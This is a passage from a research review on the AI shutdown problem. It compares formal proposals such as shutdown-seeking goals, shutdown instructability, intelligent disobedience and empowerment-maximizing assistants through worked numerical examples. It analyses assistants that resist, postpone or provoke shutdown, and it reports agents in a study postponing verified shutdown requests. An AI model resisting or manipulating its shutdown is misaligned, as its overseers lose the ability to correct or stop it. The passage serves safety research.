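The theorem's extension to many rounds covers only assistants that give almost no weight to the future, and those have little reason to resist shutdown anyway. It assumes that each safety margin is larger than anything the assistant could gain or lose in later rounds. With any weights that Nayebi's ranking allows, this requires a discount factor below 1/9, and with the weights above it must be below about 0.02. Heitzig and Potham's example used 0.99. The safety terms may even give a patient assistant a new reason to stay on, because it earns 400 points for deference in each round that it runs and presumably none once it has stopped.

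Nayebi presents the framework as a guide to what developers should estimate, and says it isn't ready to use on current language models. It is useful as a guide because it shows how large the gaps between the terms must be. But the proof doesn't cover the patient assistant that causes the problem.

### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its developers put obstacles in the way and remove them once it has done enough useful work. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. While the AI can't hack, its best way to reach the button is to work for people. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, which shows the developers that it has gained a dangerous ability.

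Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define and reward than human flourishing. They also think shutdown would be easier to train for than utility indifference, which needs an exact balance between two goals.

An AI whose goal is to be shut down has no reason to resist shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design that goes directly to shutdown whenever it can, and calls such an agent fairly safe but not very useful.

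*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) adds a second goal that applies only if the AI can't shut itself down. Conitzer imagines two sandboxes, one inside the other, with the shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability lets the AI out to press the button. For example, visiting a certain public website might open the inner sandbox, so an AI that gained free access to the web could shut itself down at once.

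With the woman's empowerment as its second goal, the assistant would never resist her pressing the switch, but it would try to get itself shut down. It might take her to the wrong clinic until she gave up on it and switched it off. If it pressed the button itself, she would lose its help on a day when she needed it. The design also works badly if she only wants the assistant off for a quiet evening, because an assistant with the goal of staying off has a reason to make itself hard to restart.

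Soares and colleagues warned that an agent with too much to gain from shutdown might do harm to provoke it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers can make misbehaviour a poor way to get shut down. They suggest a slow shutdown, which would cut the AI's computing power until it could no longer manipulate anyone, without turning it off completely. If that failed, the AI would still be switched off and its developers could try again. This is reasonable during development, but less so for someone who depends on the assistant every day.

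Conitzer worries about that kind of dependence on a larger scale. An AI might fail to reach the button for years while people come to rely on it, and then succeed. He therefore prefers escape routes that an AI either finds immediately or never finds. He also sketches a proof that the method would prevent dangerous AI, which needs four assumptions:

- Every dangerous level of ability lies above a lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
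- Developers test an AI between those two levels before building anything stronger.
- That AI escapes and presses the button at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and offers the method as an additional failsafe. It protects against an AI that has become too capable for its restraints to hold, but it is much less helpful to a principal who wants a useful assistant to stop when asked and start again the next day. Goldstein and Robinson add that such an AI may resist attempts to change its goal.

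### A principal who knows when to press

Obeying the switch protects people only if they press it when they need to. Suppose the assistant is worth +2 to the woman on an ordinary day and −30 on the one day in ten when it has a hidden fault. If she can't tell the days apart, leaving it on is worth −1.2 a day on average, however obedient it is. Switching it off every day is worth 0. If it warns her of faults, she can switch it off only on the bad days and average +1.8 a day.

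Carey and Everitt build this into a definition. An assistant is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three requirements:

- **Obedience:** it shuts down whenever the person asks.
- **Vigilance:** it ensures that the person asks whenever, on the information they have, letting it continue would be worse for them than stopping it.
- **Caution:** stopping it would not leave the person below a neutral level of well-being, on average.

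They prove that such an assistant never leaves the person below that neutral level on average. A vigilant person may ask for shutdown more often than necessary, but better information makes that less common.

Caution deals with an assistant that makes itself indispensable. Suppose the woman's assistant can cancel her bus pass and use the money to reach two more places. With the assistant running, the trade raises her empowerment from 4.09 to 4.25 bits. With it off, the trade cuts the places she can reach from four to one, and her empowerment from 2 bits to zero. An assistant that averages over predicted futures makes the trade if it thinks the chance that the switch will be pressed is below about 7%. Under utility indifference, it makes the trade whatever the chance. Afterwards the switch still works and the assistant would still obey it, but using it would leave her with only one place she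 can reach.

Carey and Everitt also consider what would happen if the person had different values and acted on them. An assistant is "non-obstructive" if, for each such change, the person does at least as well with it on as with it off. An assistant that ignores the switch because it correctly believes the woman wants help does her no harm today, but it would obstruct her if she came to want quiet and pressed the switch. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, as long as the change in values doesn't make the person less vigilant. An assistant that merely stops when it judges it should can fail to be non-obstructive.

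These requirements still allow some manipulation. For example, an assistant could manipulate people into giving it more computing power while curing cancer, because the benefit would outweigh the harm. The requirements also make constant supervision necessary.

A more basic difficulty is that vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of what is good for the person. If designers could specify that, they could have the AI maximize it directly and would need an off switch much less. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this but reply that approximations may be enough. For example, AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the person, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could stand in for caution. But their theorem requires that the person is certain to be vigilant, and they expect some existing methods not to guarantee this.

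In principle, designers could add the three requirements as constraints on any goal, including empowerment. Obedience doesn't depend on the woman's values. Caution could be approximated in bits by forbidding the assistant to leave her with fewer unaided options than she had before it arrived, which would protect her bus pass. Vigilance is much harder to express this way. If the assistant took her to the wrong clinic last week, she may have good reason to switch it off even though it still gives her sixteen places to go. An assistant that only counts places can't tell that she needs to hear about the mistake.

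## The view that some shutdowns should be resisted

Heitzig and Potham leave open whether resisting shutdown is a fault when an assistant does it only to increase human power, though every proposal so far treats it as one. They start from a duty to empower other people, especially those with little power, and note that one can defend this duty by appeal to consequences, moral rules or good character. If the duty exists, switching off a machine that someone depends on needs a justification.

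Suppose the woman's assistant also runs her insulin pump, and one night she accidentally knocks its off switch. If the assistant stops, she could be dangerously ill by breakfast and unable to restart it. She never decided to stop it, so obeying the switch would harm her without respecting any choice she made. Most people would want the assistant to keep the pump running, just as they would want a nurse to ignore something a patient said in her sleep.

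Deliberately switching the assistant off can also harm somebody else. Suppose the woman's husband can't leave his bed without the assistant, but with its help he can choose between two rooms, which gives him 1 bit. If she switches it off for a quiet evening, he has 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham's formula for several people strongly protects a person's last bit. With their inequality parameter ξ set to 1, no gain to the woman makes up for his loss if she already had at least 1 bit.

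### Guide dogs and machines that disobey

Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey a blind handler's order to go forward when a car is coming. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that AI assistants need the same ability. In Mirsky's account, an assistant infers the person's plan and checks it against standing goals such as keeping the person safe. If the plan conflicts with those goals, the assistant can suggest another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the order. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models this as a game between a human and a better-informed assistant, in which the assistant's best strategy prevents harm even when no safe route to the goal exists.

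But a guide dog disobeys by holding back, and its handler can still let go of the harness and cross alone. An assistant that refuses to stop keeps acting on the person, who may have no similar way to get free of it. The guide dog example therefore supports refusing a dangerous order to act much more strongly than it supports refusing an order to stop.

Some vehicles already override their operators. Mirsky explains that navigation suits this because it has clear goals, definite rules and reliable real-time data, whereas surgery and mental health care lack clear-cut rules and give sparse or late feedback. Looking after someone at home is probably more like surgery or mental health care than navigation. Mirsky also proposes that research begin with assistants whose goals fully match those of their human teammates, and that human designers keep ultimate control. These limits are sensible, but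 they exclude the faulty assistants that people most need to be able to switch off.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, ask who should have the last word. They want a machine to give reasons whenever it refuses, and they let the user overrule some refusals by showing authority and accepting liability. Their scheme covers orders in general. The last column applies it to stop orders:

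| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? | Effect on a stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to the user | Yes | The woman can insist on stopping her own pump |
| Danger to others | No | She can't stop the assistant while it is lifting her husband |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency | She can have it destroyed only in an emergency |
| Another task matters more | In an emergency | She can't interrupt that task without an emergency |

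The first two rows give reasonable results. The last two would let an assistant stay on to protect itself or finish its work, which shutdown research tries to prevent. Slavkovik and colleagues themselves ask whose machine it is to damage. They are also inconsistent about danger to the user. When discussing the guide dog, they say that the person should not be able to insist, but in their table they say that the person should.

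### Tying acceptable behaviour to circumstances

Thorstad defines the shutdown problem more narrowly than Thornley, who requires an agent to shut down whenever someone presses the button. Thorstad requires an agent to comply with shutdown requests, and not to prevent them, only in specified circumstances, because different behaviour may be desirable in different situations.

Thorstad focuses on circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, because the paper examines a dispute about whether AI could destroy humanity. Some people doubt that it could, since someone could switch it off, and others reply that switching it off may be difficult. An assistant that keeps an insulin pump running after an accidental press has little bearing on that dispute. Thorstad argues only that resistance may not be undesirable in every task, not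 that assistants ought to resist in ordinary circumstances.

Thorstad also drops Thornley's demand that the agent never try to cause a press, so an agent that realizes it is about to do serious harm can raise the alarm and ask someone to switch it off. This fits well with Carey and Everitt's vigilance requirement, under which an assistant must ensure that the person asks for shutdown when it is needed. However, no rule now directly forbids provoking needless presses. Thorstad still requires the agent to pursue its goals competently. This would exclude an assistant that keeps taking the woman to the wrong clinic until she gives up on it, unless being switched off is its goal.

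Such a rule works only if the agent recognizes the relevant circumstances the first time it meets them. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gave a reason to doubt that it would. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces the best behaviour in training. If the agent is patient and one such function favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping the rewards of two states outside the training data gives another function that favours avoiding shutdown. When many states can be swapped, most of the equally likely functions favour avoiding shutdown.

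Thorstad replies that someone who has never come across an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, and that current AI systems also apply general lessons to new cases. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but it drops the food when told to. It doesn't always do what he wants, but it is nowhere near attacking and eating him. These are good replies to the claim that training teaches nothing about new situations, but they are less reassuring about an assistant with a fault it can't detect. A person tempted to steal the snake knows that taking it is theft, whereas an assistant giving the wrong dose may sincerely believe that nothing is wrong.

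### When disobedience helps the person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) made an early formal case for disobedience. In its example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

In each round of their model, a person orders an action and a robot decides whether to carry it out. Both want the same result, but only the person knows what makes a result good. The robot learns this from the orders, some of which are mistakes. Milli and colleagues measure two things:

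- **Obedience:** the probability that the robot follows the order.
- **Autonomy advantage:** the average extra value that the robot produces compared with following every order.

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero. Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot has correct beliefs and takes the best action according to them, its advantage is never negative. They also prove that such a robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, although it learns more slowly from unreliable orders.

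For example, suppose the woman decides each evening whether to switch the assistant off, and one evening in five she does the opposite of what she wants. The assistant assumes that she wants the same thing every evening. If she always wants it on, it will infer this and start ignoring the switch. It will then do what she wants every evening, while an obedient assistant would do so on only four evenings in five.

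Now suppose she wants the assistant off on two evenings in five, when her sister visits, but the assistant's model doesn't include visitors. With her mistakes included, she presses the switch on 44% of evenings. Because she still leaves the assistant on most evenings, it concludes that she always wants it on and dismisses every press as a mistake. It now does what she wants on only three evenings in five, while the obedient assistant still does so on four.

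Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations in which the person's preferences depended on ten features of each action. When the robot's model left out features, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. They call this "rebellion regret". Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than one that always obeyed, so they advise designers to err toward including too many features rather than too few.

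Milli and colleagues also recommend a cautious way of learning, in which the robot adopts whatever preferences make the orders so far most likely. Such a robot follows the first order if any preferences could justify it. If it also obeys the first ten orders regardless, it can check how many of them its model can explain when each is considered on its own. Too many inexplicable orders suggest that the model is missing something, and the robot then keeps obeying. In the woman's case, the warning sign would be presses on 44% of evenings instead of the 20% the assistant expected. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

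### The assistant as judge of its own usefulness

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about this kind of disobedience, which Milli and colleagues see as a feature and Carey sees as a bug. Carey points out that a shutdown button is there in case "all other assurances failed". A robot that checks its model for some kinds of error can still ignore orders because of errors it doesn't check for.

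Suppose that of 1,000 presses of the insulin pump's off switch, 900 are accidents and 100 happen because the pump is giving the wrong dose. An assistant loses 1 point for obeying an accidental press and 50 for ignoring a justified one. An assistant that always obeys therefore loses 900 points. One that ignores the switch whenever it believes the dose is right does better only if it overlooks fewer than 18 of the 100 faults. It may well overlook most of them, because the bad sensor reading that caused the wrong dose also makes that dose look right.

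Training could make such errors more likely. Heitzig and Potham warn that an assistant might learn a "convenient" but inaccurate model of the world and fall into "wishful thinking", particularly about how people behave. For an assistant that scores better by staying on, one convenient belief would be that the woman only ever presses the switch by accident.

A switch that works only when the assistant agrees gives no protection when the assistant is wrong. *The Law of Stop* concludes that regulators should limit what a system can do before anyone needs to stop it, and should rely on external safeguards that work without its cooperation. For the woman, that could be a simple separate controller that keeps a basic dose of insulin flowing when the assistant is off. The assistant could then obey every press of the switch, even an accidental one.

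This largely answers the argument from dependence. Carey and Everitt require that stopping an assistant should not leave the person badly off, and an assistant that must resist being switched off to keep someone alive does not meet that requirement. It would also leave her without help in a power cut. The argument still has some force where no backup exists, or where a sudden stop is itself dangerous, as it would be if her husband were halfway out of bed.

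### Asking for confirmation

An assistant can guard against accidental presses of the shutdown button without refusing to shut down. It can ask whether the person meant to press it and obey if they say yes, which leaves the decision with them.

Heitzig and Potham calculate how often an assistant should ask. In their model, a person wants either A or B and names the wrong one 10% of the time. The assistant acts once it has heard the same order a set number of times in a row, and starts again if the person contradicts it. The person's chance of getting what they want, multiplied by 0.99 for each step it takes, is:

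- One order, no confirmation: 0.891
- Two orders, one confirmation: 0.964
- Three orders, two confirmations: 0.958

The assistant therefore asks for confirmation once and then obeys. (In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham reported two confirmations for the same settings.) Asking once reduces the share of mistaken orders among those it carries out from 10% to about 1.2%. By the same formula, it would ask twice if the person were wrong 30% of the time, and not at all if they were wrong 1% of the time. An assistant that maximizes channel capacity would never ask, because that measure doesn't account for human mistakes.

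The calculation assumes that waiting does the same harm whichever order the person gives. But a stop order can be far more urgent, since the assistant may be hurting the person who presses the switch. A sensible compromise is to pause at once and ask for confirmation only before permanent destruction, because a person can undo a mistaken pause. If stopping suddenly would be dangerous, the assistant could first put the husband down safely, within a time limit its designers have set.

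Checking also helps when the order may not come from the principal. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) sent stop requests to AI agents in the middle of computer tasks. When the agents could not check who had sent a request, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake requests hidden in files, while Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none of the fakes but also failed to obey nearly half of the real requests on the same tasks.

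In the main tests, agents could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or verify the operator's digital signature. In recorded conversations with software developers, they failed to comply only 1.4% of the time, but about 61% of those failures came after they had verified that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its work was "complete and unsubmitted". The postponement was a refusal, since Kimi K3 had nothing left to confirm.

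## What a press of the switch tells the assistant

An assistant can know that an order to stop is genuine and still see no reason to obey it. Whether it sees a reason depends on what it thinks the order is evidence of. In the off-switch game, a press of the switch is evidence that carrying on would be bad for the principal. In Heitzig and Potham's model of the pause and destroy buttons, presses happen at a fixed rate, and the assistant plans around them.

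### Two assistants and one switch

Suppose the woman tries two assistants that do the same work. One learns her preferences and tries to satisfy them, while the other maximizes her empowerment. As before, she can reach sixteen places with either one running and four without it. On one evening in ten she wants the assistant off so that the house is quiet. She mistakenly does the opposite of what she wants 2% of the time, so she presses the switch on 11.6% of evenings.

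The preference-learning assistant starts each evening believing there is a 10% chance that she wants quiet. A press of the switch raises this to 84%, so the assistant stops. The empowerment-maximizing assistant uses only the 11.6% chance that she presses the switch. A press cuts her empowerment from 4 bits to 2, so removing the switch raises her expected empowerment by 0.116 × 2, or about 0.23 bits, if the assistant ignores the small value of the switch as an extra option.

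| | Preference-learning assistant | Empowerment-maximizing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Before a press | Leaves the switch in place | Removes the switch |
| What a press changes | Its belief that she wants quiet | Nothing about the value of running |
| After a press, if it could carry on | Stops | Carries on |
| After a month of frequent presses | Expects her to want quiet more often | Expects more presses, so gains more by removing the switch |

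The last row goes slightly beyond Heitzig and Potham's model, which keeps the rate of presses fixed. An empowerment-maximizing assistant that learned her habits would be harder to switch off, because it would learn from each press only to expect more presses.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a machine gains nothing by waiting for presses that come at a fixed rate. Making the presses depend on what the woman wants would not be enough to change this. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) note in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an assistant using Heitzig and Potham's measure knows which goals a person might have but holds no belief about which one the person has now. They define "goal revelation" as the number of bits an observer could learn about someone's goal by watching what happens. If the woman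 wanted quiet on half of all evenings, an obedient switch would reveal 1 bit each evening if she never made a mistake, 0.86 bits if she made one 2% of the time, and nothing if she pressed at random. The empowerment-maximizing assistant uses none of those bits.

### Doubt about whether the help is working

A press can still matter to an empowerment-maximizing assistant if it doubts that it is helping. Suppose it has a hidden fault with probability m, and that a faulty assistant drives her to the same clinic whatever she asks for. She then has one outcome, or 0 bits. She has 4 bits if the assistant is sound and 2 bits if it is off. Ignoring the option that the switch adds, her expected empowerment is:

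- Remove the switch: 4 × (1 − m)
- Leave it, if she presses exactly when the assistant is faulty: 4 × (1 − m) + 2m

Leaving the switch in place gains 2m bits, which is positive whenever there is any doubt. The assistant now has a reason to defer, even though it doesn't know what she wants and isn't trying to find out.

If she errs at rate e in both directions, correct presses save 2 bits with probability m(1 − e), and mistaken ones lose 2 bits with probability (1 − m)e. The expected gain from leaving the switch in place is therefore 2(m − e) bits, so the assistant leaves it in place only if its own chance of being faulty, m, exceeds her error rate, e. With e at 2%, the gain is +0.06 bits when m is 5% and −0.02 bits when m is 1%. The off-switch game gives the same rule when the possible gain and loss are equal.

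If she presses at random, the assistant never has a reason to wait for the press. Leaving the switch in place helps only when m is above one half, and then she would have less than 2 bits on average with the assistant running, so it would do better still to switch itself off.

The same doubt makes the assistant obey. When m is 5%, a press raises the probability of a fault to 72%. Carrying on would leave her with about 1.1 bits on average, and stopping leaves her with 2. When m is 1%, a press raises the probability only to 33%, and carrying on would leave her with about 2.7 bits, which is more than she gets from stopping. Once she has pressed the switch, an assistant still has a reason to obey if it values the switch as a check on faults, but not if it values the switch only as an extra option.

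How much doubt the assistant needs depends on what she can do without the assistant's help. If she could reach only two places alone, a mistaken press would lose 3 bits and a correct one would save only 1. With e at 2%, m would then have to be above about 5.8%.

How long the fault lasts also matters. If both the fault and the shutdown are permanent, the assistant's patience makes no difference, because a long future multiplies the possible gain and the possible loss equally. But if the assistant expects the fault to clear up overnight, it will refuse a permanent shutdown even when it is certain that it is faulty today, though it would accept a one-day pause.

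In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest something close to this kind of doubt. The assistant would plan as if it might break down or become permanently corrupt at some small rate, and would count human power as negative once it is corrupt. Planning for a breakdown should discourage it from making people too dependent on it. But the assistant would still learn nothing from a press, because presses come at a fixed rate and it can already observe whether it is corrupt. Deference would need a model in which people press more often when something is wrong and the assistant can't always tell for itself.

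### How well presses track faults

People don't usually err equally in both directions. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect, or code that visibly failed a check. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects and remained confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

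Suppose the woman presses the switch on 2% of the days when the assistant is sound. If she catches 98% of faults, the assistant leaves the switch in place when m is above 2%. If the faults are silent and she catches only 20% of them, m must be above about 9%. If she still catches only 20% but presses on just 0.2% of sound days, the threshold falls to about 1%. A press is strong evidence of a fault when it is much more likely on a faulty day than on a sound one, so a press from someone who misses most faults can still be strong evidence if she rarely presses without cause.

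This matters because people check a system less as they come to rely on it. Before their main study, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews similar evidence, such as experienced developers assuming that code is correct if it passes its unit tests. When people miss faults, the switch protects them less often. But missed faults alone don't give an assistant a reason to ignore the presses it does receive, as long as unnecessary presses also become rarer.

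### A doubt that fades

The assistant's doubt about its own reliability is a doubt about facts, so experience can remove it. Suppose it starts out treating every fault rate as equally likely and learns each night whether the day went well. After n days without a fault, it estimates the chance of a fault the next day at 1/(n + 2). With e at 2%, that estimate falls below e after 49 good days, and the assistant then gains by removing the switch. This is the problem of fully updated deference again, except that the assistant has learned about its own reliability instead of her preferences. The problem is worse if the assistant can't see its faults, because it will count faulty days as good ones.

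Clark calls the value of being corrected "a wasting asset", because it falls as an agent becomes more competent. An agent that plans ahead could accept corrections while they are useful and work against its overseers later. Clark adds that oversight can be worth keeping because it stops mistakes, even if it never changes the agent's mind. In the woman's case, an assistant with a fixed belief that m is 5% would still gain 0.06 bits from a switch that cuts the power, although it would ignore a press if it could.

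Designers could therefore stop the assistant from revising m below some minimum, which would work like a rule about shutdown but take the form of a belief. In this example, even if the assistant never had a fault, leaving the switch in place would lose only 2e, or 0.04 bits a day out of 4. The loss is larger when people press more often without cause. The assistant would also be acting on a belief that its own evidence contradicts.

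### What each assistant has to know

To learn from a press, the preference-learning assistant needs a reasonable starting belief about what the woman might want, and a model of how her wants lead to her actions. The empowerment-maximizing assistant needs to know what she can do with and without it, how it might fail, and how she behaves when it does. Heitzig and Potham hope that the structure of the world is easier to learn reliably than anyone's goals. Their hope has some basis. Engineers can test how often an assistant drives people to the place they asked for and can pool the results from thousands of copies, but they have no comparable test for what someone really wants.

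It may also be easier to train a model to expect useful correction than to make it uncertain about its own objective. Clark observes that nothing in the usual post-training methods for language models creates that uncertainty. But in training on human feedback, people catch a model's errors, which could teach it to expect useful correction.

An assistant that doubts only its own effects may defer to the woman because she can detect faults, but it has no reason to defer to her as someone entitled to decide. If she switches off a sound assistant because she wants a quiet evening, the fault calculation counts that press as a mistake. Suppose she wants quiet on one evening in ten. Together with her mistakes, that means she presses the switch on about 12% of the days when the assistant is sound. If she still catches 98% of faults, m must now be above about 11% for the assistant to leave the switch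 in place. The preference-learning assistant treats the same presses as good reasons to stop.

Her presses also help only if she notices something that the assistant misses. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI loses nothing by never deferring if it can observe everything relevant that the human observes. The assistant learns something from her press if a broken sensor reports that the car has reached the library while she is looking at the clinic. But if the assistant has its own reliable record of every wrong turn, it can judge for itself whether to stop.

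Some faults may not affect the assistant's objective at all. Suppose a wiring error swaps her sixteen destinations around, so that each request always takes her to the same wrong place. Her destination would still reveal her request, so her channel capacity would remain 4 bits even though she never got where she meant to go. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that goal revelation also stays the same after such a swap, even if the person's chance of attaining each goal falls to zero. An assistant that maximizes channel capacity would see nothing to correct, however much it doubted itself. One that uses Heitzig and Potham's measure would see the fault if it knew about the wiring and knew that she was still making the same requests.

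### Weighting possible goals by belief

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground, in which the assistant starts out ignorant of a person's goals and forms beliefs about them from what the person does. It would then replace the plain sum over possible goals with a weighted one:

sum over all goals g of P(g) × C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the attainment capability from the original measure, and P(g) is the assistant's current belief that g is the person's goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the original measure can be read as the case in which every goal has the same weight. At the other extreme, when the assistant is certain of one goal, it helps only with that goal. Heitzig and Potham would move between these extremes by adjusting how fast the assistant learns and forgets.

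They don't work through an example, but the woman's switch provides one. She could have any of seventeen goals, one for each of the sixteen places and one for a quiet evening with the assistant off. If the goals have equal weight, stopping after a press scores 5/17, or 0.29, because she can then have quiet or one of four places. Carrying on scores 16/17, or 0.94, so the assistant carries on.

Now let it learn from the press. If she presses 98% of the time when she wants quiet and 2% of the time when she doesn't, one press raises the weight on quiet from 6% to 75%. The other sixteen goals share the remaining 25%:

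- Carry on: 0.25
- Stop: 0.75 + 0.25 × 4/16 = 0.82 (before rounding)

The assistant stops, as it does whenever the weight on quiet exceeds 3/7 (about 43%). It also has less reason to keep her away from the switch. While the assistant is running and will obey the switch, she can achieve any of the seventeen goals, so the score is 1. A press lowers that score by 0.71 with equal weights but by only 0.18 with updated weights, which reflects the remaining chance that she pressed by mistake.

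The mixture would also have the weaknesses of preference learning. As the weights concentrate on fewer goals, the assistant loses its reason to protect options that it thinks she won't use. If it became sure that she only wanted to visit the library, it could let her lose access to the other fifteen places without lowering its score. The theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that links empowerment to average reward would no longer apply, because it assumes evenly spread goals. The assistant would also gain by changing what she wants. Observing her honestly wouldn't, on average, shift its beliefs in a convenient direction, but persuading her that she dislikes quiet evenings would avoid the loss of 0.18.

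The assistant would inherit a long list of goals from the empowerment approach. Heitzig and Potham require every possible state of the world to belong to at least one goal, so some goal always includes the assistant being off. Such a complete list helps with the failure that Du and colleagues found when a robot's list left out the person's true destination. They also found that a robot that had pushed a block onto that destination could recover by switching to empowerment, since moving the block away would give the person more places to go. In another example, a robot that controls several doors guesses the wrong destination and opens only the door leading there, while an empowerment-maximizing robot opens both that door and the right one.

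Forgetting would also keep the assistant from becoming too sure of itself. Suppose that after years without a press, its belief that she wants quiet has fallen to one in a million. It would then take four presses to make it stop, even if it treated each one as independent evidence. If it instead took a tenth of its total probability every day and spread it evenly over the things she might want, the belief could never fall below about 0.6%, and two presses would be enough. But it would help her less efficiently on ordinary days, when it had been right about what she wanted.

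Forgetting has the opposite effect on a permanent shutdown. If the weights return to an even spread overnight, stopping tonight gains 0.57, but being unable to restart loses 0.71 on every later day, which adds up to about 70 with a discount factor of 0.99. The assistant would accept a pause but refuse to be destroyed, much as it does in Heitzig and Potham's original model. It would accept destruction only if she convinced it that she will still want it gone long after tonight.

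## Whether a different way of counting options removes the incentive

An assistant that weights goals by what the woman seems to want is already partly a preference learner. Designers who want to keep empowerment as the aim can instead change how the assistant counts options, how far ahead it looks or how strongly it maximizes. Most of these changes can be tested in the same model, Heitzig and Potham's model of the pause and destroy buttons.

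In the standard case, the principal can attain 100 goals while the assistant runs and 90 when it doesn't, the discount factor is 0.99, the exponent is −1, and the assistant expects a pause in 5% of periods. The assistant keeps its destroy button only if it puts the probability of destruction below about 0.086% per period. A change that raises this tolerated destroy rate weakens the incentive to resist. The figures below use the standard case unless noted otherwise.

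### Giving the off switch more weight

A working destroy button counts as one goal among about a hundred. Suppose it counts as w goals instead. The score for keeping both buttons becomes:

W2 = −[(1 − γp)/(y + 1 + w) + γp/(x + 1 + w) + γq/(x(1 − γ))] / (1 − γ + γq)

If the assistant expects a 1% chance of being destroyed each period, the button has to count as about 13 goals before the assistant will keep it. At 5%, it has to count as about 136, more than everything else the principal can do. Above about 8.7%, no weight is large enough to make the assistant keep the button, because scores can't rise above zero, which limits how much the option can add while it exists, and destruction removes the option along with the assistant.

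The pause button is much easier to protect, because the principal still has it during a pause. If the button counts as 10 goals, the principal has 90 + 10 = 100 while the assistant is paused, as many as with a running assistant and no buttons. The assistant then keeps the pause button however often it expects to be paused. In general, the button's weight has to match the number of goals the assistant's help adds. For someone who could attain only 10 goals alone, the weight would have to be 90.

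Designers could make the destroy button behave the same way by counting its weight even after it is pressed. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, a goal that already holds counts as attained, so "the assistant is gone for good" could still count after the assistant is destroyed. With a weight of 11, destruction leaves 101 goals, and the assistant keeps the button at any destroy rate. But the assistant scores higher while running, with 112 goals, so it still gains if it can talk the principal out of pressing the button.

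Unequal weights break one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, neutrality, which requires that a person's power not depend on which particular goals they can attain. Heitzig and Potham themselves relaxed it when they tried weighting goals by plausibility in an example about dividing resources, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) suggests giving more weight to states of the world that people value more. Large weights also reduce the effect of other goals on the score. With the destroy button weighted at 136, one more attainable ordinary goal improves the score less than a fifth as much as before, so the assistant has less reason to be helpful.

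Someone writing a list of goals can also add the weight without noticing. Heitzig and Potham warn that a hand-made list can be distorted because some goals have many more variations than others. Listing "off during dinner", "off while my sister visits" and so on would have the same effect as a weight. They suggest treating every possible state as a goal, so that the writer of the list no longer chooses which goals to include. The importance of the off switch would then depend on how finely the assistant's model of the world distinguishes between states in which the assistant is off.

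### Making the assistant easier to do without

The assistant has less to protect if its principal can manage nearly as well alone:

| Goals without the assistant | Tolerated pause rate | Tolerated destroy rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9% | 0.09% |
| 95 | 19% | 0.16% |
| 99 | Any | 0.50% |
| 100 | Any | 0.99% |

The pause button is safe once the gap narrows to a single goal, but the destroy button is never safe, because destruction still removes the two options that the buttons provide.

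The assistant won't choose to close the gap between what the principal can do with its help and what the principal can do alone. Suppose it can either teach the principal to do alone one thing that now needs help, or add one new thing they can do together. If it leaves only the pause button working, the new joint ability adds about 16 times as much to its score as teaching does, because the principal will rarely need to manage alone. If it has disabled both buttons, teaching adds nothing to its score.

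Designers would therefore have to require the assistant to teach and choose the right measure. An assistant that adds only one goal, taking the principal from 90 to 91, also tolerates a destroy rate of about 0.5%. If the target were the gap between the number of goals the principal can reach with and without the assistant, the assistant could most easily meet it by helping less.

### Caring less about later losses

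Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 has a far larger effect. The tolerated destroy rate rises to about 8.3%, nearly a hundred times the original figure, because the assistant now gives little weight to the long period the principal would spend without it.

Discounting the future this steeply gives equally little weight to every other lasting harm. If a period is a day, a loss one week away counts for less than 1% of the same loss today. In Heitzig and Potham's coma-pill example, the risk the assistant accepts before handing over the pill rises from about one in a million per period to about one in ten thousand. The assistant becomes about a hundred times more tolerant of both its own destruction and the person's ruin.

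The exponent also affects how much losses matter. For a very useful assistant, whose principal could attain only 10 goals alone, raising the exponent from −1 to −0.1 increases the tolerated pause rate from about 0.12% to 0.4%. In the standard case, the same change raises the rate only from 9.2% to 9.6%. Raising the exponent also weakens the protection it is meant to give people when they have the fewest options.

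### Planning for its own failure

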